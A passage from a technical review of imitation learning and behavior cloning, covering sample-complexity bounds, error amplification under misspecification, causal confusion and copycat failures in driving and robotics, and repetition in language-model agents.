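So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's policy disagrees with the expert on at most a fraction $x$ of runs. On the other runs, the two behave identically and incur the same cost. A disagreement adds at most $R$ to the cost of a run, so the expected extra cost is at most $Rx$. In the example with 20 situations, this argument requires only about 310 demonstrations. The full theorem has a factor of 8 because it also covers learners that assign probabilities to actions.

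The quadratic argument also estimates the chance of any mistake in a run, but by adding up the error rates of the separate steps. Suppose a clone errs on 1% of steps in runs of 100 steps. It might make one mistake in every run, or get every step wrong in 1% of runs and none wrong in the rest. The average error rate is the same, but the chance that a run contains a mistake is 100% in the first case and 1% in the second. A clone that erred once in every run would fail to match the first demonstration, so training would rule it out immediately. The policies that survive training with a relatively high error rate are those whose mistakes are concentrated in a few rare runs, so adding up the error rates of their steps counts the same bad run many times.

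The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is still correct, but when the expert is deterministic, a builder could learn more from the same held-out data by measuring the fraction of demonstrations in which the clone makes at least one mistake.

The logarithmic loss extends the argument to learners that assign probabilities. The losses for the steps add up to a loss for the whole run, just as token losses add up to the loss for a turn. The environment's contribution to the probability of a run is the same for every policy. Minimizing the loss step by step therefore selects the policy under which the recorded runs, taken as wholes, are most probable. Foster and colleagues measure how far apart the clone's runs and the expert's runs are by the squared Hellinger distance,

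$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) = \sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all possible runs and $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of $\tau$ when $\pi$ acts. The distance is 0 if the two policies produce the same runs equally often and 2 if they never produce the same run. Standard results on fitting probabilities show that $D^2$ is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a deterministic expert, the extra cost is at most $4R\,D^2$.

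That last step resolves the problem of covariate shift. The clone's run and the expert's run are identical until their first disagreement, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is acting. That probability, measured on the expert's runs, therefore applies unchanged to the clone's runs.

Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. The extra cost then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. The extra cost still doesn't depend on the horizon if $R$ is fixed. But when every step carries a cost, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total extra cost constant can grow as $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general. The clone also copies the expert's mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that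 recovering a clean policy from a noisy expert's recordings can take exponentially many recordings.

The theorem often does not apply to robots. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that when a deterministic expert takes continuous actions in a deterministic environment, the logarithmic loss fails just as counting mistakes does.

### Experiments with a learner that can represent the expert

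To test the theory, Foster and colleagues ensured that its premise held by using a neural network as the expert in each task and a network of the same design, with fresh random weights, as the learner. They varied the run length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so the expert's average stayed the same.

The researchers chose Walker2d and BeamRider because neither task gets harder as it gets longer. In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, the gap between clone and expert was about the same at every length. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the clone did slightly better on longer runs. A likely reason is that a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same skill.

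On two other tasks, the gap did grow. In one, a small transformer had to complete a string of brackets so that each closed in the right order, and the clone fell further behind as the strings got longer. In the other, a simple driving game, the decline was mild. Foster and colleagues attribute both results to the expert becoming more complicated as the task lengthens, which in the theorem means a larger $\log|\Pi|$. They support this with a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights, which rose steeply with length in the bracket task and much less in the driving game. Two tasks and an indirect measure of complexity are thin evidence, but the bracket result is a useful warning because long tasks for language-model agents are usually more demanding than short ones.

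Over one training run in the Walker2d experiment, the validation log loss closely tracked the reward that the clone earned when it acted. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards. When the premises hold and the loss function is suitable, low validation loss is a good sign that the clone will perform well.

Three years earlier, Spencer and colleagues had similarly concluded that standard benchmarks were too easy to show the failures that engineers see in real vehicles. The experts in these benchmarks were themselves networks trained in the simulator, so a similar network could represent them. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole, the maximum. It averaged 4,605 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. Its weakest result was on Ant, at 3,353 against 4,186,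 with large variation in both. Spencer and colleagues often got reasonable results for cloning where other papers had reported poor ones, by optimizing better or choosing a different model class.

### What interaction can add

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on the guarantee they give for cloning. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times $T/n$, even though mistakes are easy to recover from ($u=1$).

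Suppose each run has a $1/n$ chance of starting in an unusual situation that lasts for the whole run, and two candidate experts differ only in what they do there. There is about a 37% chance that none of $n$ runs starts that way, leaving the learner to guess which expert it is copying. A wrong guess leads to a loss of $T$ whenever the situation arises, so the expected loss is about $0.18\,T/n$. Questioning the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't choose how a run starts.

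The result concerns guarantees that hold for every task and every model class, and Foster and colleagues give several cases where interaction helps. In one, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. An interactive learner can learn the correction instead, while a clone has to learn the first action well. In another, a learner can find out at once which policy the expert is following by going to a state the expert never visits.

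The comparison also depends on whether one counts runs or labels. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, each with $T$ labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labels and study a method that asks the expert about a single state from each run, so the same number of labels covers many more runs. If an interactive label costs $c$ times as much as a recorded one, their method has the better guarantee when $c$ is well below $R/u$. For a total cost of up to $R = 1{,}000$ and a recoverability of $u = 10$, $c$ would have to be well below 100. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the method often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

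### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Every guarantee so far requires that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduce the expert. This assumption fails when a small model copies a large one, or when the expert has memory or information that the learner lacks. Training such a misspecified learner with the logarithmic loss may not find even the best policy available to it.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. An expert writes strings of $T$ zeros and ones. It flips a fair coin for each symbol on most prompts, but for one prompt in $T$ it writes only ones. The learner has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. It writes a one with probability $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt T)$ on ordinary prompts and $\sigma(\theta)$ on the rare prompts, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

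With $\theta=0$, the learner flips fair coins on every prompt, which matches the expert perfectly on ordinary prompts but fails on the rare ones. With $\theta=1$, the probability of a one on a rare prompt rises from 50% to 73%, but the chance of getting 100 ones in a row is still negligible, so the change doesn't help in practice. The learner also stops matching the expert on ordinary prompts, where the probability of a one is now 52.5% for $T=100$.

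The loss is nevertheless lower at $\theta=1$. On a rare prompt, the change reduces the loss from 69.3 to 31.3, which by itself lowers the average over all prompts by 0.38. On ordinary prompts the loss rises by only about 0.12. Training therefore settles on $\theta=1$, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. A scoring rule that failed any string with more than 50 ones would fail the expert on 46% of ordinary prompts and the clone on about 65%.

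The clone does worse relative to the best available policy as the strings get longer. Measured by squared Hellinger distance, the clone's error falls only from about 0.08 at $T=100$ to 0.06 at $T=10{,}000$, while the best available policy's error falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The clone's error therefore goes from about four times the unavoidable error to about 300 times.

Each symbol here is independent of the ones before it, so mistakes don't compound as they did in Kääriäinen's sequence, where one wrong symbol led to the next. This failure arises because the harm from a bad run is limited in practice, while the logarithmic loss on a run to which the model assigns almost no probability keeps growing with the run's length. In the total loss, a few long runs that the learner can't copy anyway can therefore outweigh all the runs it could have copied well.

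### The next-token prediction barrier

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem in general. They ask for the smallest factor $C$ that makes the following true for any expert:

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*) \;+\; (\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}).$$

The minimum is the unavoidable error, the distance from the expert to the best policy in the class. If $C$ is a small constant, training gets close to the best the model can do.

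For the logarithmic loss, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ times the logarithm of the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to the learner's. The logarithm appears because a single expert action to which the learner assigns zero probability makes the loss infinite. When the expert is itself a model whose probabilities are available, Rohatgi and colleagues can mix those probabilities into the learner's during training. This replaces the second factor with one that grows only logarithmically with the horizon and the amount of data, but the factor of $T$ remains.

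They then show that no other single-token loss would remove it. Their theorem covers any learner that constructs its policy one step at a time, even one given the expert's exact probabilities for every step so far. For some expert, such a learner has an error of order $T$ times the unavoidable one, because it has no way to determine which of several imperfect fits to the early steps will combine well with later steps.

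The proof has two limitations. Its model class has separate parameters for each step, unlike a transformer. The unavoidable error in its example is also only $2^{-T}$, so at 50 steps even the amplified error is far too small to notice. The proof rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't give a task where cloning fails noticeably. For ordinary log-loss training, the example of Jiang and colleagues avoids both limitations, since its parameter is shared across all positions and its error is large.

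How harmful misspecification looks also depends on how we measure it. Foster and colleagues show that the dependence on the horizon disappears again if the best policy is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence. This stricter measure becomes very large when the policy gives a low probability to something the expert does. The coin-flipping learner isn't close by this measure, because it would almost never write the rare string of ones.

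The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues use a statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares each candidate policy with every rival. For each whole run, it takes the ratio of the probabilities the two policies assign to that run and converts it to a score between $-1$ and $1$, so that no single run can dominate. It then picks the policy that does best against its strongest rival. This reduces $C$ to a constant, but the method must search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for a large model class.

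Rohatgi and colleagues give evidence that this difficulty is inherent. They study autoregressive linear models, which choose each token using a weighted sum of fixed features, much like the last layer of a language model. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that it is hard to find a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, no polynomial-time algorithm for this class can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of $T$.

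That left a gap between a small power of $T$ and $T$ itself. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for models with two possible tokens. Its amplification factor is of order $\sqrt T$, or of order $d$ if the model has $d < \sqrt T$ parameters. At 10,000 tokens, the amplification falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. The algorithm gives less weight to the few runs that pull training furthest off course. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient learner that must return a member of the class can do better than order $\sqrt T$ in general. Whether an efficient learner could do better by returning something outside the class is still open.

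### Evidence from language models

Language models do not seem to match human writing closely enough for the favorable theory to apply, even though they have billions of parameters and can use all the preceding text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares how unpredictable a model's own text and human text are under the model's probabilities. If the model reproduced human text perfectly, the two would be equally unpredictable, token by token. The paper tests models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Human text stayed about equally predictable throughout, while the models' own text became less and less predictable as it went on, which is a sign of accumulating error.

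Larger models were barely better at prose. The mismatch was proportional to model size raised to a power of about $-0.05$, so reducing it tenfold would take a model $10^{20}$ times as large. For code, the power was about $-0.3$, and the same reduction would take a model about 2,000 times as large.

These figures describe raw models. In practice, developers cut off improbable tokens or train models further on instructions, and both make the output less unpredictable but a worse fit to human text. The study also does not prove that the models are misspecified. Cao and colleagues explain the pattern by rare tokens that the model has seen only once, and too few examples could cause this even when the model class contains the right model. The results do show that getting close to a favorable limit can take a very large amount of data.

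The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies whether a model gives reasonable probability to the kinds of responses in its training data. For the best-fitting model, this property generalizes without any spurious dependence on sequence length. Stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most training, introduces an avoidable dependence on length.

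### Easy, intermediate and hard tasks

Spencer and colleagues sort tasks by whether the learner can represent the expert and, if it can't, by whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach. They measure the second condition with $C$, which here means the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Extra cost of cloning, with unlimited data |
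|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None |
| Intermediate ("Goldilocks") | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$ |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |

In the easy regime, the remedy is more data and a sufficiently broad model class. Foster and colleagues' theorem gives an estimate of how much data that takes. The racing-game model in Bagnell's account was outside this regime, because extra driving data did not reduce its failures.

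The intermediate bound follows from the bound for recoverable tasks, $uT\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the learner's own states. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, $\varepsilon'$ is at most $C\varepsilon$. For a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.01%, $u=2$ and $C=5$, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 100 from the quadratic bound. A drone pilot who sometimes flies close to trees and swerves away produces data that meets the condition on $C$. If the pilot always keeps to the middle of the path, a drone that drifts toward a tree is in the hard regime, where Spencer and colleagues expect that only further help from the expert will solve the problem.

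For intermediate tasks, Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator in place of the expert. The learner runs in the simulator, and training gives more weight to the recorded states that the learner visits more often than the expert did. If the weights are accurate, this removes $C$ from the bound. They suspect, but have not shown, that many real tasks are intermediate. The benchmarks they tested were all in the easy regime, where their method had almost nothing to improve.

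A language-model agent's state is the whole history so far, so the ratio for a particular history is the product of the ratios for all the actions in it. If the learner is 1.1 times as likely as the expert to take each of 100 actions, it is about 14,000 times as likely to reach the resulting history. By that measure, almost any misspecified agent on a long task would count as hard in this scheme. In practice, a model responds similarly to similar histories, so it matters more whether the demonstrations include the same kinds of situations, such as a test that fails because of the agent's own earlier edit, and show what the expert did next.

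## Causal confusion: learning the wrong reason for an action

Giving a learner more input, such as a wider camera view or a record of what has happened so far, can help it represent its expert, but sometimes it lowers the learner's held-out error and makes it worse at the task. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two imagined clones of the same driver. One receives a camera image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the clone with the full image brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes. The clone with the masked image drives well because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

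The first clone's reliance on the light is a case of causal confusion. The light is an effect of braking, not its cause, but it predicts braking well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking. It predicts just as well in held-out demonstrations, which come from the same driver, so held-out error can't reveal the mistake. Once the clone drives, the light shows only whether the clone itself was just braking.

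### When copying is the best prediction

An example shows when a learner gains by copying. Suppose a driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way. The road switches between clear and blocked on 2% of steps and is blocked half the time. The learner misreads 5% of images at random, so it is wrong on 5% of steps if it relies on the image alone.

Now let the learner also see the driver's previous action. If the driver was not braking and the image appears to show a pedestrian, either the road has just become blocked or the learner has misread the image. The probability that the driver brakes is

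$$\frac{0.02\times 0.95}{0.02\times 0.95 + 0.98\times 0.05} \approx 0.28 ,$$

so the best guess is that the driver still won't brake. The same calculation applies in reverse when the driver was braking. The learner with the lowest error rate therefore repeats the previous action whatever the image shows, and it is wrong only on the 2% of steps where the driver changes. In a rollout, it never changes its action at all. In this example, copying is the better strategy whenever the expert changes action less often than the learner misreads the scene.

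The harm also depends on how the learner turns its probabilities into actions:

| Input | Choice of action | Errors on the driver's recordings | Errors in a long rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Likelier action | 5% | 5% |
| Image and previous action | Likelier action | 2% | 50% |
| Image | Sampled by probability | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Image and previous action | Sampled by probability | 2.9% | 9.5% |

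A learner that samples its actions, as language models often do, eventually breaks the habit. In this example, the extra input then does no harm, but it doesn't improve the rollout either, despite the large improvement on the recordings.

### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games. The control tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The games were Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the control tasks, they added the expert's previous action to the numbers that describe the state, and gave the comparison policies random noise in its place. In the games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on the screen, and gave the comparison policies the ordinary screen. Both kinds of policy used the same network design and demonstrations.

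All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that didn't receive the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never matched those rewards. In Pong, the policies that received the previous action as a symbol had lower held-out loss but also lower reward.

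These tests may exaggerate the problem, because a clear symbol on the screen is an unusually convenient shortcut. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. All the policies received an overhead view, and some also received a record of the car's past positions, which is a more natural extra input than a symbol.

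| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error (reported as perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the better predictions drove about half as far. The difference in distance is more convincing than the counts of interventions and collisions, which varied a lot between tests. These figures don't show what the policy relied on, and showing that it had learned to copy would require a test of its actions.

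### Copycats and stopped cars

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides such a test. Wen and colleagues use the term "copycat problem" for a learner repeating its last action instead of responding to the situation. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step of this recording except the one where the driver pulls away, but if it controlled the car, it would wait at the light forever. They expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can work out past actions from its input. Two consecutive camera frames can be enough to reveal a past action because they show how the car moved.

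To look for copying, they trained clones on six simulated robots, using two consecutive sets of joint positions as input. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with a prediction error about a third as large on HalfCheetah and about a fortieth as large on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. Clones tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on robots where their actions were more predictable relative to the expert's.

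A clone trained on squared error averages out randomness in the expert's actions, so its actions can be predictable even if it isn't copying the previous action. In a more direct check on Hopper, the clone's internal features contained much more information about the previous action than the current action alone did.

Removing the history would not have solved the problem. On five of the six robots, clones with two observations did better than clones with one, because a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast the robot is moving. On HalfCheetah, the average reward was 820 with two observations and −38 with one.

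*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar failure called the inertia problem. A driving policy needs to know the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate. But in the recordings, a stopped car almost always stays stopped for the next moment, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. As a result, it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

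They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds. The share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. All the recordings came from one town, and the additional hours added little variety. Most of the best driving results came from policies trained on 10 hours. Of two training runs that differed only in their random seed, one produced a car that was prone to hitting others and the other a car that often stopped for no good reason.

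### Choosing among possible causes

To remedy causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues propose training policies for many possible explanations of the expert's behavior and then finding out which one works. Each of the state's $n$ separate components either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. Hopper has 14 components once the previous action is included, which gives 16,384 graphs.

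A single network covers all of them. For every training example, the computer picks a graph at random, blanks out the components that the graph excludes, and tells the network which ones it has blanked:

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X\odot G,\; G).$$

$G$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $X\odot G$ sets each component of $X$ to zero wherever $G$ has a zero. After training, changing $G$ gives the policy for another graph.

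There are two ways to choose the graph. If the learner can practice, it runs the policy for one graph through a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear model estimates how much each component contributes to the reward, and the next graph is more likely to include components with high estimates. The method repeats these steps and keeps the graph that is most likely under the final estimates. Using a linear model means the method doesn't have to try all $2^n$ graphs.

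If an expert is available, the learner collects states by running a mixture of the policies and selects the ones where the policies disagree most. The expert says what to do in these states, and the method favors the graphs whose policies choose the same actions. In the brake-light example, the learner could usefully ask what the driver does when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

On MountainCar and Hopper, choosing by reward found the correct causes within tens of episodes. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't tell its runs from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Choosing by expert queries outperformed DAgger with the same number of queries, and DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, expert queries didn't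 work. Choosing by reward improved performance in all three games, and on Pong and UpNDown it removed the harm from the added symbol.

Besides a reward or an available expert, the method needs a state whose components separate causes from everything else. The pixels of an image don't do this, since no single pixel represents the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each game screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat even without the symbol. When they replaced the three MountainCar components with numbers that each mixed all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for the version that used practice and from −140 to −165 for the version that used expert queries.

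Finding the causes from the recordings alone would be easier, but a standard statistical test for doing so failed on MountainCar. The test checks whether a component of the current state still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state, so no component can improve the prediction. The test therefore wrongly indicated that nothing in the current state causes the action.

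*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings alone. Its method compresses overhead images of traffic into 128 variables, then keeps those whose past values improve predictions of the car's speed, a test called Granger causality. Only two variables passed. Compared with earlier driving methods, the resulting policy reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. The method assumes that the learner observes everything that influences the speed. If it doesn't, a variable can pass because it shares a hidden cause with the speed, since Granger causality measures only how well one variable helps predict another.

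### Removing the previous action

If we already suspect that the learner is wrongly relying on the previous action, we don't need to search for the cause. Wen and colleagues train the learner to discard information about that action. An encoder turns recent observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder predicts the expert's action $a_t$ from them. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$. Training rewards the encoder for helping the decoder and for making the adversary fail.

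Removing everything about the previous action would go too far. The expert often does the same thing twice in a row for a good reason, and the features must still allow the decoder to predict the second action. Wen and colleagues solve this by giving the adversary the correct current action as well:

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\,\big].$$

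$E$, $F$ and $D$ are the encoder, decoder and adversary, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets the adversary's weight. The adversary already has the information that the two actions share, so the encoder is rewarded only for removing information specific to the previous action. The full method also penalizes the total amount of information in the features.

On Hopper, the adversary without this extra penalty raised the average reward from 293 to 683, even though the held-out error grew about tenfold. The full method reached 1,086, close to the 1,120 that DAgger reached with 1,000 expert queries. The expert scored 1,780. On Humanoid, the full method reached only 671, compared with 565 for ordinary cloning and 4,963 for the expert. The method needs only recordings, but somebody has to know in advance which information to remove. It has not yet significantly improved results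 with image inputs.

Dropout is a simpler method that blanks out parts of the input at random during training so that the learner can't depend on them completely. ChauffeurNet used it on the record of the car's past motion. De Haan and colleagues found that dropout helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown, but not on Pong or Enduro. On MountainCar and Hopper, it helped less than choosing a graph did. In Wen and colleagues' robot tests, dropout on past observations often reduced the reward, for example from 820 to 406 on HalfCheetah. Those observations also contain the only information about speed, which dropout removes along with the clue to the previous action. Dropout works best when the misleading information is in a part of the input that the learner can do without.

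To reduce inertia, Codevilla and colleagues trained the policy's vision network to predict the car's speed from the image. This was meant to teach the network visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as traffic lights and open road, and so make the shortcut less necessary. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some inertia failures remained.

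The misleading input can also be an object. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl and fail when someone takes the bowl away. To prevent this, people attach markers to the objects that matter and explain in words what they are doing. Each demonstration takes more effort, but people needed fewer of them and less time overall. For the same purpose, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. It can be combined with OREO, an earlier method that blanks out whole objects instead of single pixels.

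### Is the problem causal?

Spencer and colleagues object to the causal explanation. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things appear related in the data when changing one would not have the expected effect on the other. De Haan and colleagues say that the previous state and action play this role. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner observes all the relevant variables in those experiments. The expert's response to a given state is then the same whether the state came about naturally or somebody set it up on purpose:

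$$P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(s)) = P(a \mid s).$$

If so, ordinary cloning finds the right policy, given unlimited data covering every relevant state and a learner that can represent the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to covariate shift in a learner with too little data or too limited a model. The learner makes few errors, but they are concentrated in the states where relying on the shortcut does the most damage.

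In the brake-light example, the recordings contain the moments that reveal the driver's reasons. The light is still off when the driver starts to brake for a pedestrian, and it is still on when the road has cleared and the driver releases the brake. A learner with accurate vision and enough such moments would handle both correctly, even with the dashboard in view. In the calculation above, copying stops being the best prediction once the learner misreads fewer than 2% of images.

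Spencer and colleagues also ran benchmark tests of cloning with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, the average reward was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it, so the tests did not reproduce the harm that de Haan and colleagues had found. Including the previous action lowered the reward on Walker2d, from 5,349 to 4,451, and also on Ant. But results on both robots varied so widely that these differences are weak evidence about whether the previous action does harm.

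De Haan and colleagues agree with the other group that the damage appears because the learner meets different states from the expert. Both groups expect that asking the expert what to do in the learner's states would help. Both accept that cloning can fail even with unlimited data when something the learner can't observe, such as the hidden wind in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), influences the expert. They disagree about whether a learner that can observe everything must work out which inputs are causes.

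An experiment could decide between the two views by keeping the suspicious input, adding demonstrations in which relying on it would give the wrong action, and training a model that can represent the expert. If the harm disappears, the cause was a lack of data. If it remains, Spencer and colleagues are wrong about fully observed tasks. The inertia results don't settle the matter because the added data was hours of ordinary driving, which may have contained few informative restarts. The expert in those recordings was also a program that had the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, including some that the learner's camera could not show.

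Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to the right experiment in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, where they trained robot policies on histories of different lengths and on different amounts of data. On one simulated task, with 50 demonstrations and a common network design, longer histories lowered both the held-out loss and the success rate, as in the driving results. With a different design, the drop in success rate shrank as they added data, and it was no longer statistically significant with 200 demonstrations. This supports Spencer and colleagues' view, though each result comes from a single training run.

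In another task, a robot had to push a block to the center and later return it to where it had started. With little data, policies with long histories often failed at the pushing, but those that succeeded usually remembered where to return the block. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies had overfitted and then drifted into unfamiliar states. Training one policy on a mixture of history lengths made long-history policies perform as well as short-history ones, without the need to identify a misleading input. Copying may be only part of the problem with long histories. *BPP* (2026) argues that a policy can pick up irrelevant patterns over time even if its history contains no actions.

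In tasks where the learner observes everything, the evidence so far supports the explanation based on limited data and models. The causal description is still useful to a builder who can't collect more data, because it identifies the inputs most likely to mislead the learner.

### A correction that cancels what it should correct

By contrast, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) leaves a large robot policy unchanged and trains a small network to correct it. The robot's action is the large policy's action $a_b$ plus a correction $\Delta$. When a human operator takes over and performs the action $a_h$ instead, the small network learns from the difference, $a_h - a_b$.

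It seems natural to show the small network the action it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. Let $f = a_b + \Delta$ be the combined action. The training error is then

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) \;=\; (a_b + \Delta) - a_h \;=\; f - a_h ,$$

which is the error of a network that clones the operator from scratch. Since the small network receives $a_b$, it can subtract it exactly and produce any $f$ it likes. The large policy's skill then contributes nothing to the solution, and the small network has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers.

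In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that did not receive $a_b$ raised success to 95.0%. When the network did receive $a_b$, success was 40.0%, and in many failed attempts the gripper hovered above the target, making small adjustments until time ran out.

In the driving examples, more of the right data makes the learner less likely to rely on the shortcut. Here the subtraction is part of an exact solution to the training problem, and no amount of data changes that. More takeovers would still make the small network a better clone of the operator, so its low success rate does depend on the small amount of data. The remedy also depends on the network being small, because a large one could in principle infer $a_b$ from the images and cancel it anyway.

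### Repetition in language-model agents

A language-model agent normally has all its earlier commands in its input, which is one of the conditions for the copycat problem. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that such agents imitate their own earlier responses as if they were examples to follow. The models paid strong attention to the corresponding parts of previous responses. In identical states, a longer history made the agent more likely to continue as before. Wan and colleagues therefore trained agents to prefer the responses they give with a short history over those they give with a long one, which reduced the repetition and improved performance across eight environments.

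*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests how history affects an agent searching for promising candidates by removing past results from its prompt. The agent could still learn from those results through a statistical tool, but it explored more widely, which shows that seeing the history had caused it to stay close to what it had already tried. Staying close seemed to help where good candidates lay near one another and to hurt where the agent had to search more broadly. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which gives language models text versions of laboratory tests for rodents, a small model also tended to do better with a shorter history.

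An agent can also repeat itself because it neglects its history. *STAPO* (2026) gives this explanation for a small agent in a simulated household that looked at a CD, saw nothing change, immediately looked at it again, and later went back to a desk it had already visited. This agent and one that copies its last command can produce the same log, but shortening the history should help the agent that copies and hurt the one that neglects its history. The method in *DeLoop* (2026) does not require identifying the cause. It finds where an agent repeated a command and got the same result, then trains the agent to prefer the different action that later got it out of the loop.

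These agents learned their habits from general text, their prompts or practice, so the tests don't show whether cloning an expert's trajectories creates the same shortcut. To find out, researchers would need to compare two agents trained on the same trajectories, one with the expert's earlier commands in its input and one with only the results of those commands.

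## Experts who know things the learner cannot see

Hidden information differs from causal confusion because the real reason for the expert's action is missing from the learner's input. A driver on a highway watches the tail lights of the car ahead, but a drone filming the traffic from above doesn't record them. Recordings of people at work also leave out much of the reasoning behind each step. More recordings of the same kind omit the same information, so even an unlimited number of them wouldn't fix the clone.

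### Two doors

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two doors is the winning one for a whole game. On each of ten turns, the player opens one door and scores a point if it is the winning one. The expert knows which door that is and opens it every time. The learner sees only which doors the expert opens and the results.

In the recordings, the expert's first opening is equally likely to be either door, and the other nine always repeat it. A clone that has learned this picks a door at random and sticks with it. It treats its first choice as a reliable sign of which door gives the reward, as the expert's was, even though a random choice carries no information about the reward.

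| Player | Wins if the first door pays | Wins if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | (never happens) | 10 |
| Clone | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Learner that switches after a loss | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
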